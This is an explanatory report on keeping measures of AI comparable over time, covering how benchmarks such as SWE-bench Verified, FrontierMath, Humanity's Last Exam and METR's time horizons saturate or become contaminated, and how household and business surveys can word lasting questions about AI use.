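Even if a chart shows a break where the question changed, people will still compare how fast the line rises on each side, which requires an assumption about how the new wording affects the figures. Reported use rose by 3.9 points (68%) in the last year of the old question and by 7.3 points (42%) in the first eleven months of the new one. If the new wording multiplies the old figure by a constant, the percentages are the right comparison, and growth slowed. If it adds a constant number of points, the point increases are the right comparison, and growth nearly doubled.

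## How do AI benchmarks cope when their tests go out of date?

Teams that test AI models have to replace their measures much more often than statistical offices do. They use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A high score is meant to show that a model is good at something, such as repairing software or solving math problems. Like a survey question, a benchmark can stop measuring what it was designed to measure even if its wording stays the same.

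### How a benchmark wears out

AI benchmarks most often go out of date through saturation. Once the leading models score close to the maximum, the test can't tell them apart, and further progress barely changes the score. Language models now score above 90% on popular tests of general knowledge, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

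Contamination happens when a benchmark's tasks or answers end up in a model's training text. The model can then do well from memory, and it is hard to estimate how much this raises its score.

An answer key can be wrong from the start or become wrong over time. If a test asks who holds a certain office and the next election changes the answer, a model that knows the new officeholder will lose marks. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, removed saturated questions from AA-Omniscience, its benchmark of factual knowledge, and revised questions that were ambiguous or wrong.

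New tools can also turn a hard question into an easy one. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes testing its expert-level academic questions on models with and without web search. If a model answered a question correctly only with search, a person checked the question and removed it if the answer was easy to find online, because it tested looking things up rather than expert knowledge.

### Two coding tests that failed an audit

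For about 18 months, SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of how well AI can program. Its 500 problems come from 12 public software projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and must repair the code. It passes if the repaired code passes hidden tests, most of them taken from the project's own fix. OpenAI created this version in 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and discarded the faulty ones.

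The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models, OpenAI's engineers audited 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports material flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the hidden tests required an implementation detail that the description did not mention. One test, for example, requires a function named "get_annotation", so a model that fixes the fault with a function of another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not ask for.

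The benchmark has 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the total. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, so the best models were already close to that limit.

The audit also found signs of contamination. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Those problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about equal to the gain in the best score over the previous six months.

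OpenAI then used another of its models to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for some problems. Gemini did so when given only a problem's ID. This is strong evidence that all three had seen some of the problems in training, but it doesn't show how much this affected their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, still lists the benchmark on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but labels it "Flawed".

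OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In a second audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, while experienced engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

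If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes probably came from lax tests that accepted incomplete repairs. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

Tests that are too strict reject correct answers, much as a survey misses AI users who say no, and lax tests accept wrong answers, much as a survey counts non-users who say yes. A benchmark can have both faults, so it may be unclear whether its scores are too high or too low overall.

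### FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam

Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, reached its ceiling 14 months after it opened. Its best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, according to the Chinese news site QbitAI. GPT-5 Pro later solved 13% of the 48 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38%. QbitAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Epoch AI both call the tier saturated.

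Contamination was a reasonable worry, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI keeps the other 20 to itself. If GPT-5.4 Pro had learned from the solutions, it should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see, but it solved 25% of those and 55% of the withheld ones, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI could see and 42% of the withheld ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with so few problems in Tier 4, the check could only catch a large effect. Contamination could explain little of a 97.6% score, since a model can't score that high without solving nearly all the withheld problems too, assuming the revised version still has a similar share of them.

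Humanity's Last Exam was designed to avoid early saturation by using questions that models of the time got wrong. Contributors submitted more than 70,000 questions. About 13,000 of these were too hard for several leading models, and human reviewers cut those to 2,700, later reduced to 2,500. The first published scores were below 10%, partly because the test was made of questions that models had just failed.

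Selecting questions this way also picks up mistakes. If the official answer is wrong, a model that gives the right one is marked wrong, and the question passes the filter. The makers rewarded people who reported errors and removed the errors they confirmed. They also released HLE-Rolling, a version that they keep correcting and in which they have replaced some easy questions with harder ones. Scale Labs presents it as a replacement for when leading models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the score above which the remaining failures reflect bad questions more than the models' abilities.

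That point may be close. The best score on Scale Labs' leaderboard is 54.8%, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model with tools.

HLE-Diamond, a refined version of HLE, has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. In tests by Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and GPT-6 Astra 64%. Both got 78% on the reasoning questions, so the whole gap comes from the knowledge questions, where they scored 58% and 50%. If three-quarters of the questions had tested reasoning, the scores would have been 73% and 71%. The mix of questions therefore helps define what the test measures, just as the list of technologies does in Eurostat's survey.

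### Re-basing an index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on several benchmarks. When one of them goes out of date, Artificial Analysis re-bases the index by removing the old test, adding a harder one, setting new weights and scoring the models again. In the example below, two models take a saturated test and a harder one. Each test counts for half of the index. The company then replaces the saturated test.

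| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated test | 96 | 94 | 2 |
| Harder test | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Old index | 78 | 72 | 6 |
| Replacement for the saturated test | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| New index | 55 | 40 | 15 |

Neither model has changed, but the top score has dropped by 23 points and the gap has more than doubled.

The real index has behaved similarly. When Artificial Analysis replaced three older tests in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to the news site The Decoder. For version 5, in October, the company removed three benchmarks, added two and upgraded three more. The gap between the best model and the best "open-weights" model (one that anyone can download, or soon will be able to) grew from 3 points to 12.

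A point on the new scale is also a different size. AI companies let users choose how much effort a model puts into a task. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings was 20 points in the previous version and is 29 in version 5. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the gap grew from 10 points to 20. Because one gap grew by 45% and the other doubled, neither adding a constant nor multiplying by a constant would convert old scores into new ones. Anyone trying to splice the Census Bureau's two AI series faces the same difficulty.

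Artificial Analysis lists nine versions of the index between January and November 2026, and none of the tests in the January version remains in its original form. The researcher Sebastian Raschka's online gallery of AI models stores scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in separate fields. A model with no version 5.0 score gets "N/A", even if it has an older one.

Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track models on one continuous scale. A survey team could similarly update its headline question while keeping a separate series comparable over time.

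### Adding longer tasks to the same scale

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, avoids some of these problems by measuring in the time a skilled person needs for a task, which doesn't depend on AI. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation.

1. People with the right skills do the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
2. Each model attempts each task about eight times.
3. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
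4. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

If a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks, half of five-hour tasks and 10% of 25-hour tasks, its time horizon is five hours.

METR's method needs tasks that are too long for the best models, and by early 2026 METR was running out of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a post by a METR researcher, puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. An estimate from a test this close to saturation could be off by a factor of several.

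METR keeps its benchmark current by adding longer tasks and recalculating every model's horizon. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also changed or removed tasks that were confusing, had scoring errors or were easy to pass by a trick. When it re-estimated 14 models, their horizons changed somewhat. Horizons are still measured in human time, so the new figures can replace the old ones on the same chart.

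In a later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Progress on tasks that a computer can check may therefore be a poor guide to progress on work that needs judgment, and adding more computer-checkable tasks would not reveal this.

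The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling of time horizons need not mean steady progress in what models can do.

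The longest tasks also have the weakest human data, because METR more often has to estimate their times instead of measuring them. The results depend increasingly on how analysts handle such gaps. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in its statistical model had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, while earlier models' horizons changed less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent analysis published under a pseudonym, tested several ways of treating uncertain human times. The horizons' doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in human times as large as the usual differences between people could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler notes one untested risk to the growth rate, that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. Surveys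 of AI use similarly disagree about levels but broadly agree about growth.

### Linking tests through models that took several

A model released in 2026 and one from 2023 may have no useful test in common, because the old tests are too easy for the newer model and the new tests are too hard for the older one. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index compares them using models from the years between, which were evaluated on both old and new tests. The index currently combines 41 benchmarks.

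The index uses item response theory, a statistical method that educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. For each model and benchmark, Epoch AI assumes

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is how sharply the score rises around that point as capability increases. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, illustrate the slope's effect.

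| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI separates models near its own level better than WeirdML does, but it saturates sooner. A model needs to gain about 13 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML.

A simple case shows how the linking works. Suppose that an old benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and that every slope is 0.1.

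1. Model B scores 73% on the old benchmark. Its capability must be 140, because 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.1 × 10)) = 0.73.
2. Model B also takes a new benchmark and scores 27%. That puts the new benchmark 10 points above model B, at 150.
3. Model C takes only the new benchmark and scores 50%. Its capability is therefore 150.

Model C never took the old benchmark, but the formula predicts that it would have scored 88%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together instead of step by step, with a range of plausible values for each. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the group sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, a common scale like this also lets researchers detect a sudden acceleration in progress.

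The chain's estimates depend on accurate scores for the models that connect the benchmarks. Suppose model B had memorised part of the old benchmark and scored 88% instead of 73%. Its estimated capability would rise to 150, and the estimates of the new benchmark's difficulty and model C's capability would both rise to 160. Model C's estimate would be 10 points too high because of contamination in model B's score. With 41 benchmarks and many connecting models, one such error distorts the estimates much less, but contamination that affects many old tests at once would not average out.

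Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks and may publish only their best results. To reduce selective reporting, it runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards. A single scale also hides differences in kind, and a highly specialised model can get a low score despite being excellent in its field. The method needs what survey researchers call measurement invariance, meaning that a benchmark's difficulty has to be the same for every model.

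Scores on the index can also change after publication, because Epoch AI refits the whole scale each time it adds new results. A model's score may shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again.

### How far the comparison with surveys goes

Benchmarks, like survey questions, stay fixed while AI changes, but researchers can give a new benchmark to an old model. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, it found that models scored two points lower on average on the new version, with a median difference of 0.6. This was in effect a parallel run, of the kind the Census Bureau appears to have skipped in November 2025. A benchmark team can do this years later, as long as the old models are still available. A survey team that writes a better question in 2026 can only ask people to remember what they used in 2023, and people will answer based on what they now think of as AI.

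When a company withdraws an old model, benchmarks can no longer test it or use it as a grader, and many benchmarks use one AI model to grade another. Artificial Analysis has twice had to change graders in its index after the developer withdrew a model. Scores also depend on how a model is run, so re-running an old one means choosing its settings. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scores 35 on version 5 of the index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort. METR switched to different testing software when it added its longer tasks, so the changes in the 14 models' horizons have at least two possible causes. A model built after a test was published may also have memorised it, which would give it an advantage over earlier models.

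A benchmark tests the system itself, while a survey also depends on what respondents think the system is. Some firms may have changed their survey answers when the Census Bureau renamed AI "super intelligence" in October 2026, but the new name could not affect any model's score on a mathematics test. Benchmarks have a different problem because developers want high scores and can train for them. Survey respondents rarely care as much about the result, though executives who feel pressure to report AI use may care nearly as much.

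Surveys of AI use also have a true value to estimate, because once a survey team has settled on a definition, some particular share of firms uses AI, even if nobody knows what it is. An index of 58 or a capability of 150 doesn't estimate any such share, and Epoch AI calls its absolute values meaningless without a comparison. Re-basing therefore does less harm to a benchmark index than to an official statistic, for which governments may have set percentage targets. Results near 100% also mean different things in surveys and benchmarks. Gallup's 99% for products with AI in them could simply be true, whereas a score of 98% on FrontierMath leaves little room to measure how much better the next model is.

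Linking is also harder with people. A survey team could ask some respondents both the old question and the new one, as Epoch AI does with models that took several tests. But while a model that starts each test afresh has no memory of the one before, people remember the question they have just answered and may adjust their second answer to fit the first.

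## How should a question about AI use be written to last?

Researchers cannot go back and ask their 2023 respondents a better question, so most of the work of keeping a survey trend usable comes before they first ask the original question.

Statisticians have started to agree on some rules for such questions. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, set up a subgroup of national statisticians, policymakers and academics. ITU's *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) recommends that household surveys ask about conscious use, and that each question concern a specific activity or area of life. The subgroup did not propose finished questions because its members wanted more cognitive interviews first. In September 2025, ITU's wider expert group extended the subgroup's mandate and asked it for draft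 question sets (ITU, 2025). The subgroup submitted a second report, ITU's *EGH subgroup on measuring the use of AI through household surveys* (2026), the following August.

### Conscious use

The subgroup concluded that surveys can't measure general AI use very well by asking directly, because people often overlook embedded AI, so it settled on measuring conscious use. The policymakers its members spoke to still wanted figures on general use, for example to see which groups are falling behind.

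The drawback is that the trend then depends partly on how companies label their products. Suppose a phone maker adds the word "AI" to a photo-sorting feature that has run unnoticed for five years. The phone's owners become conscious users of AI, and reported use rises although nobody is doing anything new. If companies later stop advertising AI because everyone takes it for granted, reported use could fall again.

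"Conscious" can also mean several things. The ITU subgroup includes people who notice that an app they already use has gained AI features. In 2023 the UK's Office for National Statistics asked how far people had "chosen to use" AI in the past month, which seems to leave out anyone who only noticed it. Eurostat's survey of individuals covers only generative AI. In *Measuring how people use AI*, a presentation for Eurostat, Attwenger (2024) explains that generative AI has a clear scope and that people know when they are using it. But this meant the question would miss some tools already in use, such as AI assistants and AI-powered search.

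Two Austrian surveys show how much results can differ between a narrow and a broad question. *Measuring Artificial Intelligence use in Austria, 2024* (Kuersten, 2025) reports that 31% of people in Statistics Austria's 2024 survey had ever used generative AI. A year later, a survey for a trade association and Google Austria found that 70% used some kind of AI tool, at least seldom. That survey was online only, while Statistics Austria interviewed some people by telephone, so the broader question probably accounts for only part of the 39-point gap.

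### Activities or areas of life

The ITU subgroup advises against asking simply "Have you used AI?", since people may not know what counts as AI. It considered two replacements. An activity-based question asks whether someone has used AI to do something specific, such as translate a text or generate an image. A domain-based question asks whether they have used it in an area of life, such as work or education.

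People recognise activities more easily than domains, but the list of activities needs frequent updates as new uses appear, and each update makes it harder to compare years. Domains change much less and match the way governments organise policy, but people may not connect a tool with a domain unless the question gives examples, such as using AI to look for a job. The subgroup did not choose between them.

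Describing AI use by activity can also cause errors that updating the question doesn't fix. Statistics Austria asks whether people have ever used AI tools "to generate texts, images or other content". When it tested the question on users in 2025, some had used ChatGPT or the translation service DeepL but did not think of that as generating content. Eurostat's 2025 question similarly refers to creating content. Its explanatory note mentions asking a tool a question as one kind of input, but the note helps only people who read it or hear it. People who use a chatbot only to look things up could easily say no.

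Eurostat then asks users whether they use AI for private purposes, work or formal education, and lets them tick more than one. It took this format from an existing question about online learning. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1864* (2026), which sets out the data that countries must collect in 2027, uses the same three domains. They will probably still make sense in 2035, because a person can use a chatbot, an agent or something not yet invented for work. But if use for work rises, the domains alone won't show whether people are writing more emails with AI or have started handing whole projects over to it.

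Since each format covers the other's weakness, a survey needs both, with the domains in the part that stays fixed.

The subgroup also suggests an open-ended question about other uses in the early rounds, to find out what the list has missed. People revealed such a gap in the American Community Survey when they wrote "tablet" in its "other" box. There is a good case for keeping the question permanently, because new uses of AI will keep appearing after the early rounds. Someone has to read and sort the answers, though, and some people tick "other" without saying what they mean.

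### Product names and reference periods

An annex to the ITU report lists the questions that several countries and organisations use. These questions differ a lot in the products they name and the period they cover.

| Survey | Reference period | Products named |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Ever | ChatGPT, DeepL, Microsoft Copilot, Google Bard |
| Brazil, 2025 | Last 3 months | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, WhatsApp's Meta AI |
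| Eurostat, 2025 | Last 3 months | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, LLaMA, Midjourney, DALL-E |
| UK, 2023 | Past month | None |
| UN Development Programme, 2025 | Past 12 months | ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Microsoft Copilot |

Some of the names were out of date before the ITU published the list. Google renamed Bard as Gemini in February 2024. A 2023 South Korean survey in the same annex also names Bard. LLaMA is a family of models, and most people who use one through WhatsApp will know it as Meta AI, the name used in Brazil's question. DALL-E was the image generator in ChatGPT until OpenAI replaced it in March 2025, just before Eurostat's interviewers started work.

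An outdated product name probably does little harm when the list also includes ChatGPT. The products listed matter more when they change the scope of the question. Brazil's list includes an AI tool inside a messaging app, which should remind people of embedded AI they might otherwise leave out. Eurostat's list includes two image generators, while Brazil's includes none. These lists could explain part of any difference in reported use between Brazil and the EU.

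Leaving out product names would avoid the problem, but people would then have to know what a term like "generative AI" means. One solution is in the European Commission's rules for 2027, which define the item as any use of generative AI tools in the last three months and name no products. The products in the questionnaire can then change while the definition stays the same.

The reference period also affects how long a question stays useful. "Have you ever used AI?" stops distinguishing between respondents once nearly everybody has tried a chatbot, and a 12-month period still counts many people who tried one and gave up. Three months is a reasonable compromise, and Eurostat and Brazil already use it.

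The EU's own three-month reference period is slightly ambiguous, however. The regulation sets the reference period as the first quarter of 2027 and the interviews for the second quarter, while the question refers to the last three months. Someone who first used a chatbot in May and answers in June should say no under the regulation but yes under the question's wording. While AI use is growing quickly, countries that interview later in the quarter could get slightly higher figures.

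### Awareness and frequency

Lau and Nugroho explain that Gallup's 2026 World Poll asks whether people have heard of AI before it asks whether they use it, and skips the later questions for those who haven't. Because the poll covers many countries where AI is still new, this avoids asking people about something that means nothing to them. It also lets Gallup track awareness over time.

Evidence from the United States, however, favors asking about use first. In the Real-Time Population Survey's experiment, asking about awareness first missed about a tenth of users. Eurostat asks about use first, then lets non-users say that they did not know the tools existed. In 2025, 9% of non-users in the EU gave this as their main reason for not using them, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026). Asking about use first looks better where most people have heard of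 AI. Elsewhere, Gallup could test the two orders on random halves of its sample in a few countries.

Frequency questions become more useful as AI spreads. In the same Eurostat survey, 64% of people aged 16 to 24 had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with 33% of all adults up to 74. Once nearly everyone in a group answers yes to a yes/no question, only a question about how often they use AI can show further growth. A team needs to start asking it well before then, so that the new trend overlaps with the old one while both are informative.

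Gallup's finer scale for daily users is therefore worthwhile. The ITU subgroup also made frequency one of its five priorities, along with use, awareness, domains and activities. One suggestion was the categories "rare", "frequent" and "near-constant", but these would probably date badly as people's idea of frequent use changes, a problem that counting days avoids.

Questions about the effects of AI fit better in a temporary module than in a permanent survey. Goldschlag argues that firms can judge these effects while they are adopting AI, but will find it harder after years of making other changes around it.

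### A fixed core and a changing module

The parts of a survey question go out of date at different speeds, so a survey team can plan to change them on different schedules. Eurostat already does this in part, keeping a core section for a few stable indicators and updating the rest of its survey of individuals every year.

For questions about AI, the plan could look like this:

| Part | What it contains | When it changes |
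|---|---|---|
| Definition | What counts as use, for the survey team and interviewers | Only with the start of a new series |
| Core | Use by domain, and frequency | At most every five years |
| Module | Particular activities, and an open question | Every two years |
| Examples | Names of products | Every year, by a published rule |

The EU's timetable is a good reason to keep product names separate. Eurostat starts planning each survey about two years ahead. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the legal texts for the 2023 survey were already published and the 2024 survey was nearly ready. Attwenger explains that AI questions could not go in until the 2025 survey. The first EU-wide figures came out in December 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release. A product list written at the start of that process would often be out of date by the end.

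A rule for examples could require the survey to name the five tools that respondents most commonly reported using in the last round, under their current names. The team would publish the list before interviews begin. Each country could have its own list, as in Gallup's poll. The rule should also forbid examples that widen the scope of the question, because they would change what it measures without anyone deciding that it should. If the core question doesn't mention agents, for instance, a product that is mainly an agent should not be added until the next revision.

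Each time the module or core changes, some respondents need to get the old version, but this group can be small. Statistics Austria's 2024 survey had 5,774 respondents. If a fifth of them got the old version and the rest the new one, the team could measure the resulting shift in level to within about three percentage points, for answers of around 30%. An even split would narrow this only to about 2.4 points. The EU survey reached around 330,000 people in 2025, according to Our World in Data, so giving a tenth of them the old version would measure the average shift to within about half a point. These margins would be somewhat wider after weighting, and the shift may differ between languages.

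Publishing and archiving the full questionnaire in every language and mode, with the date of each change, would let analysts judge for themselves which changes matter. The ITU annex gives Austria's wording with "Google Bard" and dates it to 2025, but the version Kuersten describes from user tests that year has "Google Gemini". An analyst who finds a small jump in the Austrian figures would want to know which wording people saw in which year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1484* (2023) requires countries to describe questionnaire changes that affect comparability over time.

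### A sample set of questions

A set of questions built on this plan might begin with this introduction: "The next questions are about AI tools. These are programs or features that can answer questions, write, make pictures or carry out tasks when you ask them to. Examples are [this year's list]. Please don't count AI summaries that appear automatically in search results."

The core would then have three questions.

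1. In the last 3 months, have you asked an AI tool to do anything (a) for your job, (b) for school, university or a course, (c) in your private life? (Yes, no or not sure for each.)
2. On how many of the last 7 days did you ask an AI tool to do something?
3. On the most recent of those days, how many times did you do so? (Once, two to five times, or more than five times.)

The headline figure would be the share of people who say yes to any part of the first question. The module would come after the core questions, so that changes to it could not affect the core answers.

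4. In the last 3 months, have you done any of these?
   - Read an AI summary at the top of search results
   - Used an AI feature inside another program, such as one for email, documents or photos
   - Made or changed a picture, video or sound with AI
   - Written or changed computer code with AI
   - Had an AI tool carry out a task by itself while you did something else
5. Have you used AI in any other way? If so, how?

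Everyone would get every question that applies to them, even if they answered no to the first. Under the European Commission's rules for 2027, only people who say they have used the internet in the last three months are asked the AI question, so someone who uses a chatbot but doesn't think of that as using the internet would never be asked.

#### Three difficult cases

A woman whose only contact with AI is reading the summaries above her search results should answer no to the first question and tick the first item in the module. The headline figure then counts people who asked an AI tool for something, and the module separately counts people who only read what a search engine offers. This distinction becomes less clear if she types a follow-up question under a summary. By the definition, she has then asked an AI tool for something, so her answer becomes yes. If search engines turn into chatbots,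 the headline figure will rise for this reason, and the module should help explain the rise.

A man who presses a button labelled "Summarise" in his email program has used AI by the definition, but he may not feel that he asked a tool for anything, and the button may not mention AI. He might therefore say no to the first question and yes to the one about features inside other programs. The survey team could track how many people answer this way over time. Adding "by typing, speaking or pressing a button" to the first question might also help people count this as use. If the program summarises his meetings automatically and he never notices, he will say no throughout, which is correct if the survey measures conscious use.

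The agent is the hardest case to measure. Suppose a shop owner set one up in January to answer customers' emails at night, and takes the survey in June. She has not asked it for anything in the last three months, so she answers no to the first question and zero to the second, although it works for her every night. Only the module records her use. A survey that kept the wording of the first two questions for years would show a fall in AI use as people moved from chatbots to agents that need less attention.

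The first question therefore needs another sentence: "Include anything that a tool is still doing for you because you set it up earlier." The second should count the days on which an AI tool did something for the person, rather than the days on which they asked it to. The third still can't measure how much work an agent does. The shop owner's customers would count as users only if they knew they were asking an AI tool.

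These changes make the questions longer, which gives people more to misread. Nobody has tested this set, so the next step would be cognitive interviews that include people who use agents.

### What this would cost

Members of ITU's expert group supported more work on AI in September 2025 but worried about adding questions to household questionnaires that were already long. An EU framework regulation limits the whole survey of individuals and households to 139 variables, and the sample set would use 11 of them, or about 8%, on one topic. Eurostat had room for three AI questions in 2025. To limit the burden on respondents, it asked non-users only for their main reason for not using AI.

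Survey teams under this pressure tend to cut the detail that a lasting question needs. When the Census Bureau tested its internet supplement in 2023, it shortened a question about how often people had been unable to use a device, because the old version took too long. The new version offered only yes or no as answers, as Katz and colleagues describe. A detailed question about how often people use AI could be shortened in the same way.

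Running the module only every second year, or giving it to half the sample, would reduce the cost. Insee, the French statistical office, already asks some of its household technology questions only every two or three years (*Surveys on digital usage*, 2026). The core alone would need five variables.

Testing also costs money, and Statistics Austria had neither the time nor the budget for cognitive interviews before its 2024 module. Its staff looked instead at feedback from telephone interviewers, the share of people who chose "no opinion" and the number of missing answers they had to estimate. These checks are cheap and worth doing everywhere, but they only find questions that people struggle with, so they miss anyone who confidently misreads "generate content".

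A more basic objection to changing the examples every year is that a new list can itself change the figures. For familiar devices, the effect may be small. Katz and colleagues took the name PlayStation out of a question about devices that play through a television, and seven of the 20 people they interviewed still mentioned it when asked for examples. They also stopped reading out examples of smart watches and fitness bands unless someone needed them, and nobody needed them. But the Census Bureau suspects that in 2013, tablet brand names led some people to overlook their desktop computers.

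AI is probably closer to the second case, since people agree less about what it includes than about what a games console is. A survey team could check by giving last year's list to a random tenth of its sample each year. If answers to the two lists matched for several years, the team could drop the test, and if they didn't, it would know how much they differed.

### What AI companies' data could add

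No wording can get people to report AI use they don't notice, such as when AI is embedded in other software. Companies know when their software runs an AI feature, even if the user doesn't. Usage data from AI providers, often called telemetry, could therefore show how quickly this unnoticed use is growing. It could also measure how long agents work and how many tasks they finish, which people can only guess at.

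Telemetry can't replace the survey, because each company sees only its own users. Suppose 30% of adults use one company's AI and 20% use another's. The share who use at least one could be anywhere from 30%, if everyone who uses the second also uses the first, to 50%, if no one uses both. Measuring the overlap requires asking people directly or matching accounts across companies.

Goldschlag also warns that a company may stop publishing statistics when it no longer profits from them, which is a serious weakness in a series meant to last decades. He recommends agreements under which AI companies share data with statistical agencies. The agencies could then match records of the businesses that buy AI services to their confidential records of firms. The Census Bureau already does something similar with patents.

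The Bureau could use such matching to check survey answers directly. If a firm pays for an AI service and tells the Bureau that it doesn't use AI, either the question missed the firm's AI use or nobody uses what the firm bought. The Bureau could track the share of paying firms that say no, and a rise over several years would be a warning of drift. Firms whose staff use free chatbots or personal accounts would not appear in the purchase records, so the Bureau would still need the survey to find them.
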